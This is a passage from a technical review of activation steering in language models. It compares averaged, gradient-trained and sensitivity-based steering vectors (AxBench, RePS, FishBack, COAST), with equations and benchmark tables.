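More data will not remove a confound, because every new pair may contain it. In Xenos and colleagues' experiment on skewed topics, subtracting the confounding direction restored the vector's performance, but this required knowing what the confound was.

For GRACE, Robertson and colleagues had GPT-5 write five contrasting pairs of instructions per concept and combined each pair with 100 questions. If some pairs give a noticeably different direction, the method averages only the largest group of pairs with similar directions. For a vector that makes Gemma 2 2B invent facts, this filtering dropped two of the five pairs at most layers and raised the score by 3.19 points. In Gemma 3 27B, it lowered the score for the same concept by 1.34 points in matched tests. The outlying prompts may therefore contain useful variety, and similarity alone isn't enough to decide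 which ones to remove. After adding a small trial run to decide when to filter, Robertson and colleagues used filtering in only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

Another approach is to write pairs that differ in very little besides the behaviour. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) contains a good example, although it describes the experiment as a language model directly reading and writing another network's weights, not as steering. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had often repeated the same lines until it ran out of space, and the edit made these loops much less common.

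Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The algebra is short, as Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between their average activations, scaled to length one, gave a loop direction v. At two layers, Astra then edited the matrix through which the layer adds to the residual stream. A column wⱼ of this matrix is a vector that the layer adds in proportion to an internal activity mⱼ. Astra replaced 64 columns in each layer with

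wⱼ − β(v · wⱼ)v

At β = 1, a column no longer adds anything along v. Astra used β = 6, so a column that had pushed the model toward looping now pushed it away five times as hard. The total change to the layer's output is

−β [Σⱼ mⱼ (v · wⱼ)] v

This is a multiple of v, and the multiplier varies from token to token with the activities mⱼ. In an earlier version that edited every column, the loop direction raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to between 33% and 48%, depending on β. A random direction gave 12.5%. Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by keeping v and training the part that sets the strength.

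Both Wang and colleagues and Barry found that Astra's synthetic texts gave a better direction than the small model's real outputs. Barry built the alternative by using a repetition detector to label parts of the real outputs as looping or productive and subtracting their averages. For each direction, Barry then solved an optimisation problem to choose eight columns in each layer and the size of their changes. These are the resulting scores (%), where IFEval is a test of following instructions:

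| Direction | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| From real outputs | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| From Astra's four text pairs | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |

The written pairs gained about four points on both mathematics tests and lost slightly on IFEval. A likely reason is that each pair holds the subject of the reasoning constant. In real outputs, loops tend to come late in long answers, so a difference in averages may also reflect position and length. Eight short texts did better than a large supply of real examples, though the evidence covers only one behaviour in one small model.

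### The wrong layer or position

A vector may also fail because the experimenter adds it at the wrong layer. Tan and colleagues fixed one layer for each model after finding that the best layer was much the same across many datasets. Robertson and colleagues argue that the best layer depends on the concept, and that tests at a fixed layer can make a good vector look bad. Their results for Gemma 3 27B partly support both views. The best layers ranged from 28 to 49, but 16 of the 20 concepts did best between layers 28 and 34. The best layers in Llama 3.3 70B were more spread out. The best strength also varied, from 1.5 to 4.75 in Gemma 3 27B, so testing at a fixed strength could be as misleading as testing at a fixed layer.

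Testing every combination is expensive because each test requires the model to write many replies. GRACE narrows the search by measuring how well the differences agree at each layer:

A = average cosine similarity between all pairs of differences Δᵢ and Δⱼ

It takes these differences at the last token of the prompt and searches only the 15 layers with the highest A. As a result, getting within 5% of the best score found took 8.2 tests on average instead of 13.7, and the best score hardly changed.

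The last token of the prompt was a good place to measure agreement, but averaging activations over the whole reply gave vectors that steered better. For some concepts, the best-scoring layers also differed between the two positions. With the Golden Gate Bridge vector in Gemma 2 2B, the restricted search missed the best layers and lost 9.14 points. Robertson and colleagues recovered the loss by including the 15 best layers from each position. They recommend this wider search whenever the correlation between the two sets of agreement scores is below 0.2. Across all 60 combinations of model and concept, the wider search reduced the number of losses greater than one point from eight to four.

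### Behaviours with no single direction

The remaining possibility is that a behaviour corresponds to different directions in different contexts. An average would then be a compromise between them, however clean the data. Robertson and colleagues measure this with what they call granularity:

G = γ / A

where γ is the average cosine similarity between differences that share a question but come from different instructions. If G is well above 1, the instructions agree on a direction for each question, but that direction changes from one question to the next. Robertson and colleagues average G over all layers, and compute it before any steering.

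Across the 60 combinations, G had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score found and 0.44 with the number of tests needed to approach it. Concepts with high granularity tended to be harder to steer and slower to search. But the first correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores, and individual concepts often don't fit the pattern, as these results for Gemma 3 27B show. The last column gives the average score when the model received the extraction instructions as a prompt instead.

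| Concept | Granularity | Best steering score | Prompting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 0.73 | 91.3 | 89.6 |
| Apathy | 0.82 | 74.2 | 63.7 |
| Professional tone | 0.83 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Evil | 1.02 | 79.8 | 85.6 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.06 | 81.9 | 86.1 |
| Needless numbers | 1.15 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| References to media | 1.18 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

Granularity is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict whether one vector will be enough for a concept. Apathy had low granularity but the lowest steering score of all 20 concepts, while references to media had the highest granularity and a good score. Apathy was also hard to produce by prompting, perhaps because the judge marked down apathetic replies as incoherent.

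Robertson and colleagues also divided the variation in direction by source. The choice of question accounted for 42% and the choice of instruction for 16%, while the remaining 42% depended on the combination of the two. They also tested three fixes on eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Giving more weight to consistent instructions raised the average score by 0.1 points, and dropping the least consistent instruction lowered it by 0.7. Steering along the main axis on which the questions differed lowered the score by 18.8 points, because that axis had little to do with the concept.

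The experiment tested three vectors, all made by averaging activations, and none removed the effect of the question. The paper concludes that no single vector can, but the results support a narrower conclusion because the experiment did not include gradient-trained vectors, which can give stronger control.

Braun concludes from this kind of disagreement between examples that a single direction is often too simple for the behaviour. Robertson and colleagues argue instead that a useful vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. Their measurements are compatible, because Braun counted how many individual answers moved the right way at one layer and one strength, while Robertson and colleagues searched many settings for the highest average score. That average can be high even if the vector fails on a substantial minority of questions. It also gives half its weight to coherence,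 so a fluent reply that ignores the concept would score about 50. Counting the failures at each concept's best layer and strength would show how much of the unreliability a better search can remove.

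## Vectors trained by gradient descent

Averaging methods compute a vector from activations, and the experimenter checks its effect on the model's output afterwards. Gradient descent instead optimizes the vector for the output directly. On a benchmark of open-ended steering, the best single vectors trained this way score about three times as high as differences in means. But an early trained vector came last on the same benchmark, so performance depends heavily on the loss and the details of training.

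### Training with the weights fixed

The experimenter collects prompts and, in most cases, replies that show the behaviour. The vector v starts at zero or at small random values. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples with αv added at the chosen layer, and a loss L measures how far its output is from the desired one. Backpropagation, the algorithm that normally trains a network's weights, computes how L would change with each entry of v. The weights stay as they are, and only the vector moves:

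v ← v − η ∇ᵥL

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the same vector enters at every token position t, its gradient adds up the contributions from all of them:

∇ᵥL = α Σₜ ∂L/∂h′ₜ

When v starts at zero, the first step moves it in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a small change. Each later step recomputes the gradient with the current vector in place, so it can reflect how the nonlinear layers above respond to a large edit. The experimenter stops after a set number of passes through the data, or when the score on separate prompts stops improving.

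In the earlier example with two coordinates, every gradient lies along the informality coordinate, so a vector trained from zero never picks up the topic. A vector trained on real data can. If the informal replies are mostly about parties, the vector can lower the loss by making the model more likely to write about parties, even if the prose doesn't become less formal.

### Likelihood, preferences and reward

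The simplest loss is the negative log-likelihood of a target reply y to a prompt x:

L(v) = −Σₜ log pᵥ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here pᵥ is the probability the steered model gives to each token of the reply. Ordinary fine-tuning usually lowers the same loss by changing the weights.

A preference loss uses two replies to each prompt, y⁺ with the behaviour and y⁻ without it. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares how much the vector has changed the probability of each:

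Δ = log [pᵥ(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x)] − log [pᵥ(y⁻ | x) / p(y⁻ | x)]

L = −log σ(αβΔ)

Here p comes from the unsteered model, σ is the sigmoid function, and β is a constant such as 0.1. Training draws α at random between −1 and 1. When α is negative, the vector's sign is reversed and y⁻ becomes the preferred reply, so training produces a single vector that works in both directions.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the original for drastic changes. To see how this could happen, suppose that a programming answer which mentions the Golden Gate Bridge starts with a log-probability 200 lower than the ordinary answer's. A vector that narrows this gap by 50 gives Δ = 50. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the loss is then −log σ(5), or about 0.007, so further training can barely reduce it. But the ordinary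 answer's log-probability is still 150 higher, so the model will hardly ever mention the bridge.

Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares the two replies under the steered model alone:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y⁺|) log pᵥ(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) log pᵥ(y⁻ | x)

Dividing by the lengths |y⁺| and |y⁻| stops long replies from dominating the loss. The original model is used only to set the weight β⁺, which is its gap in log-probability between the two replies, with a minimum of 1. In the bridge example β⁺ is 200, so the loss stays high until the steered model assigns a very high probability to the answer with the bridge.

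RePS also trains the vector to suppress the concept. It removes any positive component of the activation along v,

h′ = h − max(0, h · v) v / ‖v‖²

and computes a second term Δ⁻, in which y⁻ is the preferred reply. The full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). During training, RePS varies the positive strength at random, which Wu, Yu and colleagues found made training much more stable.

Reinforcement learning needs no target replies. The model writes its own with the vector added, a program gives each one a reward r, and training raises the average reward. In its simplest form, the update follows

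E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇ᵥ log pᵥ(y | x)]

where b is a baseline such as the average reward. Replies that do better than the baseline become more probable and the others less so. This suits mathematics, where a program can check the final answer but many different solutions would be correct.

### AxBench and its first ranking

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared trained vectors with averages, SAEs, fine-tuning and prompting on the same concepts in *AXBENCH*. They took short descriptions of concepts from automatically labelled SAE directions, with 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models had been instruction-tuned, which means trained to follow requests.

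Each concept had 144 training examples. For half of them, GPT-4o mini answered an instruction while working the concept into its reply. For the other half, the model to be steered answered different instructions normally. The steering test used ten more instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths. Five of these instructions were used to pick the best strength for each method and concept, and the other five were used to measure the result.

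A language model judged each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply that scores 2 for fluency, 2 for instruction-following and 1 for the concept gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a vector can't do well if it fills the text with the concept but ignores the user's question.

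The benchmark also tests whether each method can detect a concept in existing text. The detection figure below is the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Both columns are averages over the four settings.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
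| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE direction, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on likelihood | 0.912 | 0.026 |

LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, and LoReFT trains activation edits that depend on the activations themselves. The prompting method puts an instruction describing the concept, written by another language model, before the user's request. The score for full fine-tuning comes from only 20 concepts in the smaller model.

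ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. During training, it computes the reading h · v at every token, sets negative readings to zero and uses the average of the k largest as the steering strength. The loss combines likelihood with a penalty on the remaining readings. At test time, the method adds the vector at a fixed strength, as is done with a difference-in-means vector. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference in means, and at any given level of instruction-following it included the concept better than every other vector.

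How well a method detected concepts was a poor predictor of how well it steered. Probe weights detected concepts as well as any method but steered worse than SAE directions, which fits the gap Li and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. Choosing SAE directions by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The SAE results may also reflect bad labels, because the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words, and steering with a direction won't produce the labelled concept if the label is wrong.

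The benchmark's data may have put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while Gemma wrote the negative ones in reply to other instructions, so the subtraction captures differences in author and subject as well as the concept. A 2026 baseline from Xenos and colleagues subtracted the average over all concepts instead and scored 0.565 on ten AxBench concepts. This score is only loosely comparable with 0.239 because it covers fewer concepts, but it suggests that a better choice of what to subtract could narrow the gap between averaged and trained vectors.

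### How later training changed the ranking

The vector trained on likelihood came last in AxBench, yet the same form and essentially the same loss did well a few months later. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained with varying strengths and searched 72 combinations of settings for each pairing of a loss with a form. They also rebuilt the data so that each instruction had one reply with the concept and one without. Averaged over the same four settings, their steering scores were:

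| Form | BiPO | Likelihood | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 0.192 | 0.650 | 0.720 |
| LoRA | 0.176 | 0.640 | 0.714 |
| LoReFT | 0.076 | 0.751 | 0.770 |

The likelihood-trained vector rose from 0.026 to 0.650. Much of the original failure may have come from AxBench training this vector at one strength and testing it at others. A single vector trained with RePS scored higher than the original LoRA result and nearly matched LoReFT's. At layer 10 of the smaller model, it even beat prompting, 0.756 to 0.698. In the 9-billion-parameter model, though, prompting scored higher, at about 1.07 versus 0.892 for the better of the two RePS vectors.

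The advantage of RePS over likelihood shrank in larger models. In tests on 100 concepts with longer replies, RePS vectors scored 1.230 in Gemma-3-12B and 1.269 in Gemma-3-27B, while likelihood vectors scored 1.219 and 1.228. Prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched 168 combinations of settings for these models, and they suggest that the longer search helped every method. If so, part of RePS's lead in the small models came from limited tuning of the likelihood method.

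The results were different for suppression. The researchers rewrote the instructions to bring up a concept, then applied each vector with a negative strength to keep the concept out. RePS did slightly worse than likelihood training in all four settings with the smaller models. It did better in both settings with the larger models, scoring about 1.03 in each, while likelihood training scored 0.91 and 0.94. Prompting again did best, with scores of at least 1.26 in every setting.

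Another way to narrow the gap with prompting is to train a second network to generate a steering vector from a written description of the concept. After training on thousands of descriptions, such a network has matched prompting and worked on descriptions it had not seen. Still, Heyman and Vandeputte reported in 2026 that activation steering often does worse than prompting. They treated a prompt as a form of activation steering and found that popular steering methods do not reproduce how a prompt changes the activations.

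### Separating the form from the estimator

A difference in means may score low because no single added vector can produce the behaviour, or because one can and averaging failed to find it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) draws on a companion piece named for this distinction, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. Hewitt thinks that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while keeping the quality of the text, and that differences in means "don't work particularly well" by comparison.

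The results for RePS support the distinction. In the "one vector" row, the score ranges from 0.192 to 0.720 depending on the loss. The three forms in the RePS column, all trained with the same loss, differ by less than 0.06. For these concepts, the choice of estimator mattered far more than the form, so AxBench's 0.239 and BiPO's 0.192 do not show that one vector was insufficient.

This also means that an averaged vector's failure to steer a behaviour is only limited evidence that no vector can. A trained vector can agree less closely with the individual differences if that improves the output. Experiments would have to show whether it succeeds on the concepts that Robertson and colleagues found hardest to steer, and a fair test would tune the averaged and trained vectors equally. Wu, Yu and colleagues took the score for the difference in means from AxBench instead of computing a new one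 from their matched replies, so their results may exaggerate the benefit of training.

If a trained vector fails, that is also only weak evidence against its form of intervention. In the larger Gemma models, LoRA and LoReFT scored below a single vector, with LoReFT falling to 0.436 in the 27-billion-parameter model under RePS. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a longer search might have found better settings for both. A successful result does prove that the form can achieve that result.

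Hewitt trains vectors with a likelihood loss and a KL penalty, which limits how far one probability distribution can move from another. Such a penalty can protect fluency by discouraging changes the task doesn't need. Hewitt uses the vectors mainly to question the linear representation hypothesis, and disputes the objection that trained vectors are less natural than averages.

### How much of fine-tuning a vector recovers

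Reasoning is a harder test than adding a concept, because a correct solution needs many consistent steps. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector at the end of every layer with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise. The paper compared these vectors with full fine-tuning on the same reward.

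For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this means 32 vectors with 4,096 entries each, or about 131,000 trained numbers. The table shows accuracy (%) on 500 test problems, averaged over eight attempts at each. The last column shows the vectors' gain as a fraction of the gain from full fine-tuning.

| Benchmark and model | Untrained | Vectors | Full fine-tuning | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
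| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92 |

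The vectors recovered between 80% and 116% of the gain. Some of these percentages make the vectors look better than they are, because a model that scores about 1% probably leaves its answer out of the required box as often as it gets the arithmetic wrong. Part of the gain with either method then comes from learning the format. The instruction-tuned Llama is a better test because it already answered two thirds of the GSM8K problems correctly. Its vectors recovered all of the gain on GSM8K and 92% on MATH.

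Sinii and colleagues argue that the vectors amplify reasoning skills the model already has, based on their working assumption that a vector can only strengthen existing features. The result fits that assumption but doesn't test it, since vectors at every layer could also combine with the model's nonlinear parts in new ways. The experiment also provides little evidence about a single vector at one layer, which has far fewer degrees of freedom.

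The small number of trained entries may have helped with generalisation. After training on GSM8K, three of the four models scored higher on the harder MATH problems with vectors than with full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, reached 48.7% with vectors and 40.8% with fine-tuning. When the models were trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, vectors did slightly better than fine-tuning in only one model. Sinii and colleagues tried few training settings, so a more thorough search might change some of these comparisons.

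### Training on a single example

A vector has so few entries that one example can be enough to train it. Researchers tested this on a habit of Gemma-2-2B, which tends to take back false statements. If they asked what Albert Einstein was best known as and began the model's reply for it with "musician", the model would usually continue with "Just kidding!" and explain that Einstein was a physicist. They trained vectors on one example at a time, either to make a chosen continuation more likely or to make the retraction less likely. The second loss is

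L(v) = −log(1 − pᵥ(y | x))

where y is the retraction.

These vectors generalised from one example, removing phrases such as "Just kidding!" from all of the model's replies, including those to other questions. A vector from Contrastive Activation Addition did the same. But the model never kept up the false story. It would call Einstein a musician and then, without any warning, describe the theory of relativity.

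To test whether this was a failure, the researchers measured how likely each kind of text was under the base model (Gemma before instruction tuning), given ordinary truthful replies as context. A consistently false story was by far the least likely. An abrupt switch from falsehood to truth was much closer in likelihood to a truthful reply. Some of the vectors trained to promote a continuation, at layers 11 and 13, produced text that was more likely than either the abrupt switches or the averaged vector's output.

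By this measure, the model produced quite ordinary text when steered with the trained vectors. A human reader would still find the contradiction strange, but neither the loss nor the surprise score penalises it enough. The experiment gives encouraging evidence of how well a vector can generalise from little data, but it also shows that a vector can reach a low loss without producing the behaviour the experimenter intended.

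### Searching over text instead

An experimenter can also keep the activations untouched and search for words that have the same effect as a vector. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tested this with vectors that make a model answer in German. The vectors were differences in means between German and English examples, one at each of four layers. Akar added them at the tokens that the chat format places between the user's prompt and the reply, and recorded the resulting activations as targets t. The search then looked for a suffix s to the prompt that would bring the unsteered activations a close to those targets:

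L(s) = Σ ‖a(x, s) − t‖²

The sum runs over the four layers and the tokens between prompt and reply. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't work. Akar's method, ActGCG, adapts the Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm. At each step it uses the gradient to list promising replacements for every token in the suffix, tries 512 versions of the suffix, each with one token changed, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The suffix starts as 20 copies of the letter x and goes through 250 steps.

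In Gemma-2-2B, suffixes fitted to individual prompts produced German replies to 86.7% of 30 prompts. Adding the vectors themselves at the same positions gave 90%. Suffixes chosen to make the reply begin with a fixed German sentence, without an activation target, gave only 36.7%. Activations were therefore a better target than the words of a reply, although Akar tried only one German sentence.

A single suffix for many prompts was less reliable. One trained on 20 prompts worked for 90% of them and for 73.3% of new ones. Halfway through another search, Akar asked GPT-5.5 to rewrite the suffix as fluent text, then continued the search. The resulting suffix worked on 96.7% of new prompts, and on all of them when transferred to Gemma-2-9B. The final loss was about the same as without the rewriting, so the distance between activations evidently doesn't capture everything that matters for generalisation.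 The fluent rewrite may have made the request for German more explicit, in which case the method had partly become ordinary prompting.

These results help explain why prompting competes so well with steering. For a behaviour as simple as answering in German, a short text can reproduce almost all of a vector's effect. Searching over text also has a practical advantage, because once the experimenter has found the suffix, anyone can use it through a chat interface without access to the model's activations.

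### The price of training

Computing a difference in means requires choosing examples, a layer, a token position and a strength. Gradient training also requires choosing a loss, a learning rate, a batch size, a number of passes through the data and often a range of training strengths. Finding a good vector may therefore take many training runs; Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 72 and 168 combinations for each method. The finished vector takes no more compute to use than any other, but a team that makes only a few training runs could easily conclude that a good loss doesn't work.

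Tuning also makes a vector more likely to score well because of flaws in the scoring. AxBench reduces this risk by choosing the steering strength on one set of instructions and testing on another, but a language model judges both sets. If that judge overrates a certain style, testing on separate instructions won't reveal it. Human ratings, or a judge from a different family of models, would be a better check.

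Trained vectors can also be harder to explain. When a difference in means behaves strangely, the experimenter can check how else the two sets of text differ. A trained vector depends on the training text, the loss, and everything the model does after the edit. Sinii and colleagues tried to interpret their trained vectors by comparing each one with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the vector at layer 17 was closest to those for words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 to those for words such as "because" and "therefore".

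These lists make sense for mathematics, but at layer 2 the closest tokens came from programming and from the names of people and places. Sinii and colleagues explain these less convincingly, suggesting that code resembles formal mathematics and that word problems contain many names. They also acknowledge that later layers may transform a vector before it reaches the output, which is a particular problem for one added so early. Removing each layer's vector in turn and checking which kinds of error return would test more directly what each one does.

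## Directions computed from the model's own sensitivity

Gradient training accounts for the later layers only through many small updates, whose combined result is hard to explain. A more direct approach is to measure how those layers respond to a small push and compute a steering vector from the measurements. Some methods use these measurements to reach a chosen concept while disturbing the rest of the output as little as possible. Others look for the pushes with the largest effect and then check what they do. These aims conflict because a push that changes the output a lot can easily change the wrong things.

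### What the Jacobian measures

Let h be an activation at one layer and z the resulting activation at a later layer. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of z with respect to h. For a small push δh, it predicts the change in z:

δz ≈ J δh

The Jacobian depends on the prompt, since attention and the nonlinear parts of each layer respond differently to different inputs.

A difference in means shows how activations differ between two sets of text, while the Jacobian shows how the later layers turn such differences into changes in the output. A large difference can have no effect on the output, as with topic in the earlier two-coordinate example. The output may also depend heavily on a direction along which ordinary activations hardly vary, which a difference in means would barely reveal.

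A model's next-token prediction is sensitive to relatively few directions in its activations. *FishBack* estimated the effective number of directions, a count that gives little weight to directions with little influence. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, the median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In two 8-billion-parameter models whose activations have 4,096 entries, the medians were between 3 and 6, although these counts cover only the 50 most influential directions.

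A push also changes direction as it passes through the layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors trained at different layers to improve reasoning. When a push from an early layer reached a later one, it was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there. We therefore can't reliably infer what a direction means at one layer from what it means at another unless we track how the layers between them change it. For small pushes, we can compute this change with the Jacobian.

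The Jacobian can also be used directly for steering. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a modified Jacobian that reproduces the model's calculation for one particular input. In one experiment, the paper computed this matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the token vectors of "Here is a painting of the", and added the result at an intermediate layer. The model's output then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The added vector depends on the new prompt, so this method differs from steering with one fixed vector.

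### The least disturbing step

FishBack measures the cost of a push by how much it changes the model's next-token prediction, using the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. For a small push,

cost ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀHJ

Here J is the Jacobian from the edited layer to the final one. H is the covariance of the vectors that turn the final activation into token scores, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives the tokens. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the edit's effect on these probabilities more intuitively, as half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, under the same weighting. The effect is zero when every score rises by the same amount, because the probabilities stay the same, and it is small when only the score of a very unlikely token changes.

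The method also needs a measure of the concept. FishBack takes a difference in means β at the final layer and carries it back to the edited layer:

q = Jᵀβ

A small push δh then raises the concept score by q · δh. An average still defines the concept, and G only affects how the method reaches it.

The problem is to minimise ½ δhᵀGδh while keeping q · δh equal to a chosen change ρ. At the minimum, no small adjustment that preserves the concept change can lower the cost. This is true only if the gradient of the cost, Gδh, is a multiple of q:

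Gδh = νq

If G has an inverse, then δh = νG⁻¹q, and the requirement q · δh = ρ gives ν = ρ/(qᵀG⁻¹q). In a real model, some directions have no measurable effect on the output, so G has no inverse. FishBack uses the pseudoinverse G⁺, which inverts G along the directions that have an effect and sets the rest to zero. The solution is

δh = ρG⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

The formula assumes that q itself lies among the directions that affect the output.

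For example, let G = diag(4, 1), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. Both coordinates affect the concept equally, but the output is four times as sensitive to the first. Then G⁺q = (0.25, 1) and qᵀG⁺q = 1.25, so the best step is (0.2, 0.8). The table compares it with two other steps that produce the same concept change.

| Choice | Step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FishBack's formula | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| Leave the first coordinate alone | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
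| Ignore G and follow q | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.625 |

The best step still uses the sensitive coordinate a little, because that coordinate also helps the concept.

Ignoring G here disturbs the model 56% more than necessary. FishBack's appendix proves an upper limit on this excess. If the model is κ times as sensitive in its most sensitive direction as in its least, following q disturbs it at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times as much as the optimal step. For κ = 4 this limit is 1.5625, so the example is the worst case for that κ. If q lay along one of the coordinates, following it would be optimal. The correction therefore helps only if the concept involves directions with different sensitivities.

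### Gains on verb endings

FishBack's experiments steered models to change a verb's form from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran", in sentences where the model already expected a suitable verb. Each method had to raise the new form's share of the probability, relative to the old form, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The experiments measured side effects as the KL divergence among all the other tokens. The table shows each alternative method's median side effect divided by FishBack's at the same target share, so numbers above 1 favour FishBack. The results for the 8-billion-parameter models come from early and middle layers.

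| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| FishBack without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack had fewer side effects than Contrastive Activation Addition in about 70% of cases in each model. Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses the difference in means, was the better choice in the remaining cases and takes much less compute.

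The comparison with the version without G is the most informative test of the theory. FishBack recomputes its direction for every sentence, which alone could give it an advantage over a fixed vector. The version without G also recomputes its direction but follows q, so the gap between the two comes from the G correction. This gap was no longer significant at about three quarters of the depth of the 8-billion-parameter models.

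The layers between the edit and the output also matter. A version that used H at the edited layer without carrying it back through J had median side effects 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's in GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times in Qwen3 8B, depending on the layer. In the larger models, this version's direction was almost parallel to q, so H alone corrected very little.

However, the steps FishBack applies differ from the ones its formula gives. To make steady progress, the method fixes the cosine similarity between the step and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models, and uses the formula only for the remaining part. In the larger models, the formula's steps had median similarities to q of 0.68 to 0.87, so the applied steps turned further from q than the formula's steps did. In the worked example, a similarity of 0.5 would give the step (−0.37, 1.37) at a cost of 1.20, almost twice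 the cost of ignoring G. The measured gains are therefore good evidence for the whole procedure but weaker evidence for the formula.

Missed targets also complicate the comparisons, which include only cases where both methods succeeded. In Qwen3 8B, FishBack reached 68–75% of its targets, Contrastive Activation Addition 52–55%, and the version without G only 23–36%. The ratio of 2.45 therefore comes from a small and perhaps unusual set of cases.

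FishBack argues that three concepts are enough, because its theorem about local cost holds for every concept. The theorem does apply to all of them, but the size of the gain varies with how each concept spreads across sensitive and insensitive directions. Verb endings also involve only a single next token, so the experiments provide no evidence about changes in tone or honesty, which play out over a whole reply.

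*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the same formula on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For small pushes, the measured change in the model's prediction was 0.948 to 1.224 times the change the formula gave, with a median of 1.000. Picozzi also averaged G over a set of prompts to compute reusable updates. These worked on new prompts and disturbed the model's behaviour on reference text less than updates that ignored G. FishBack's advantage therefore may not depend on computing a new direction for every sentence.

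### Side effects priced by activation covariance

Computing G requires many passes through the model. COAST, from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, uses statistics of the activations instead. It starts from a given target direction d and looks for a new activation x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀM(x − h), where M is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text

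The new activation must have the same length as the old one and a chosen cosine similarity with d. Nguyen and colleagues want to protect all the model's other features, but nobody has a complete list of them. They assume that a direction along which activations are often large contains features worth protecting, so movement along it should carry a larger penalty.

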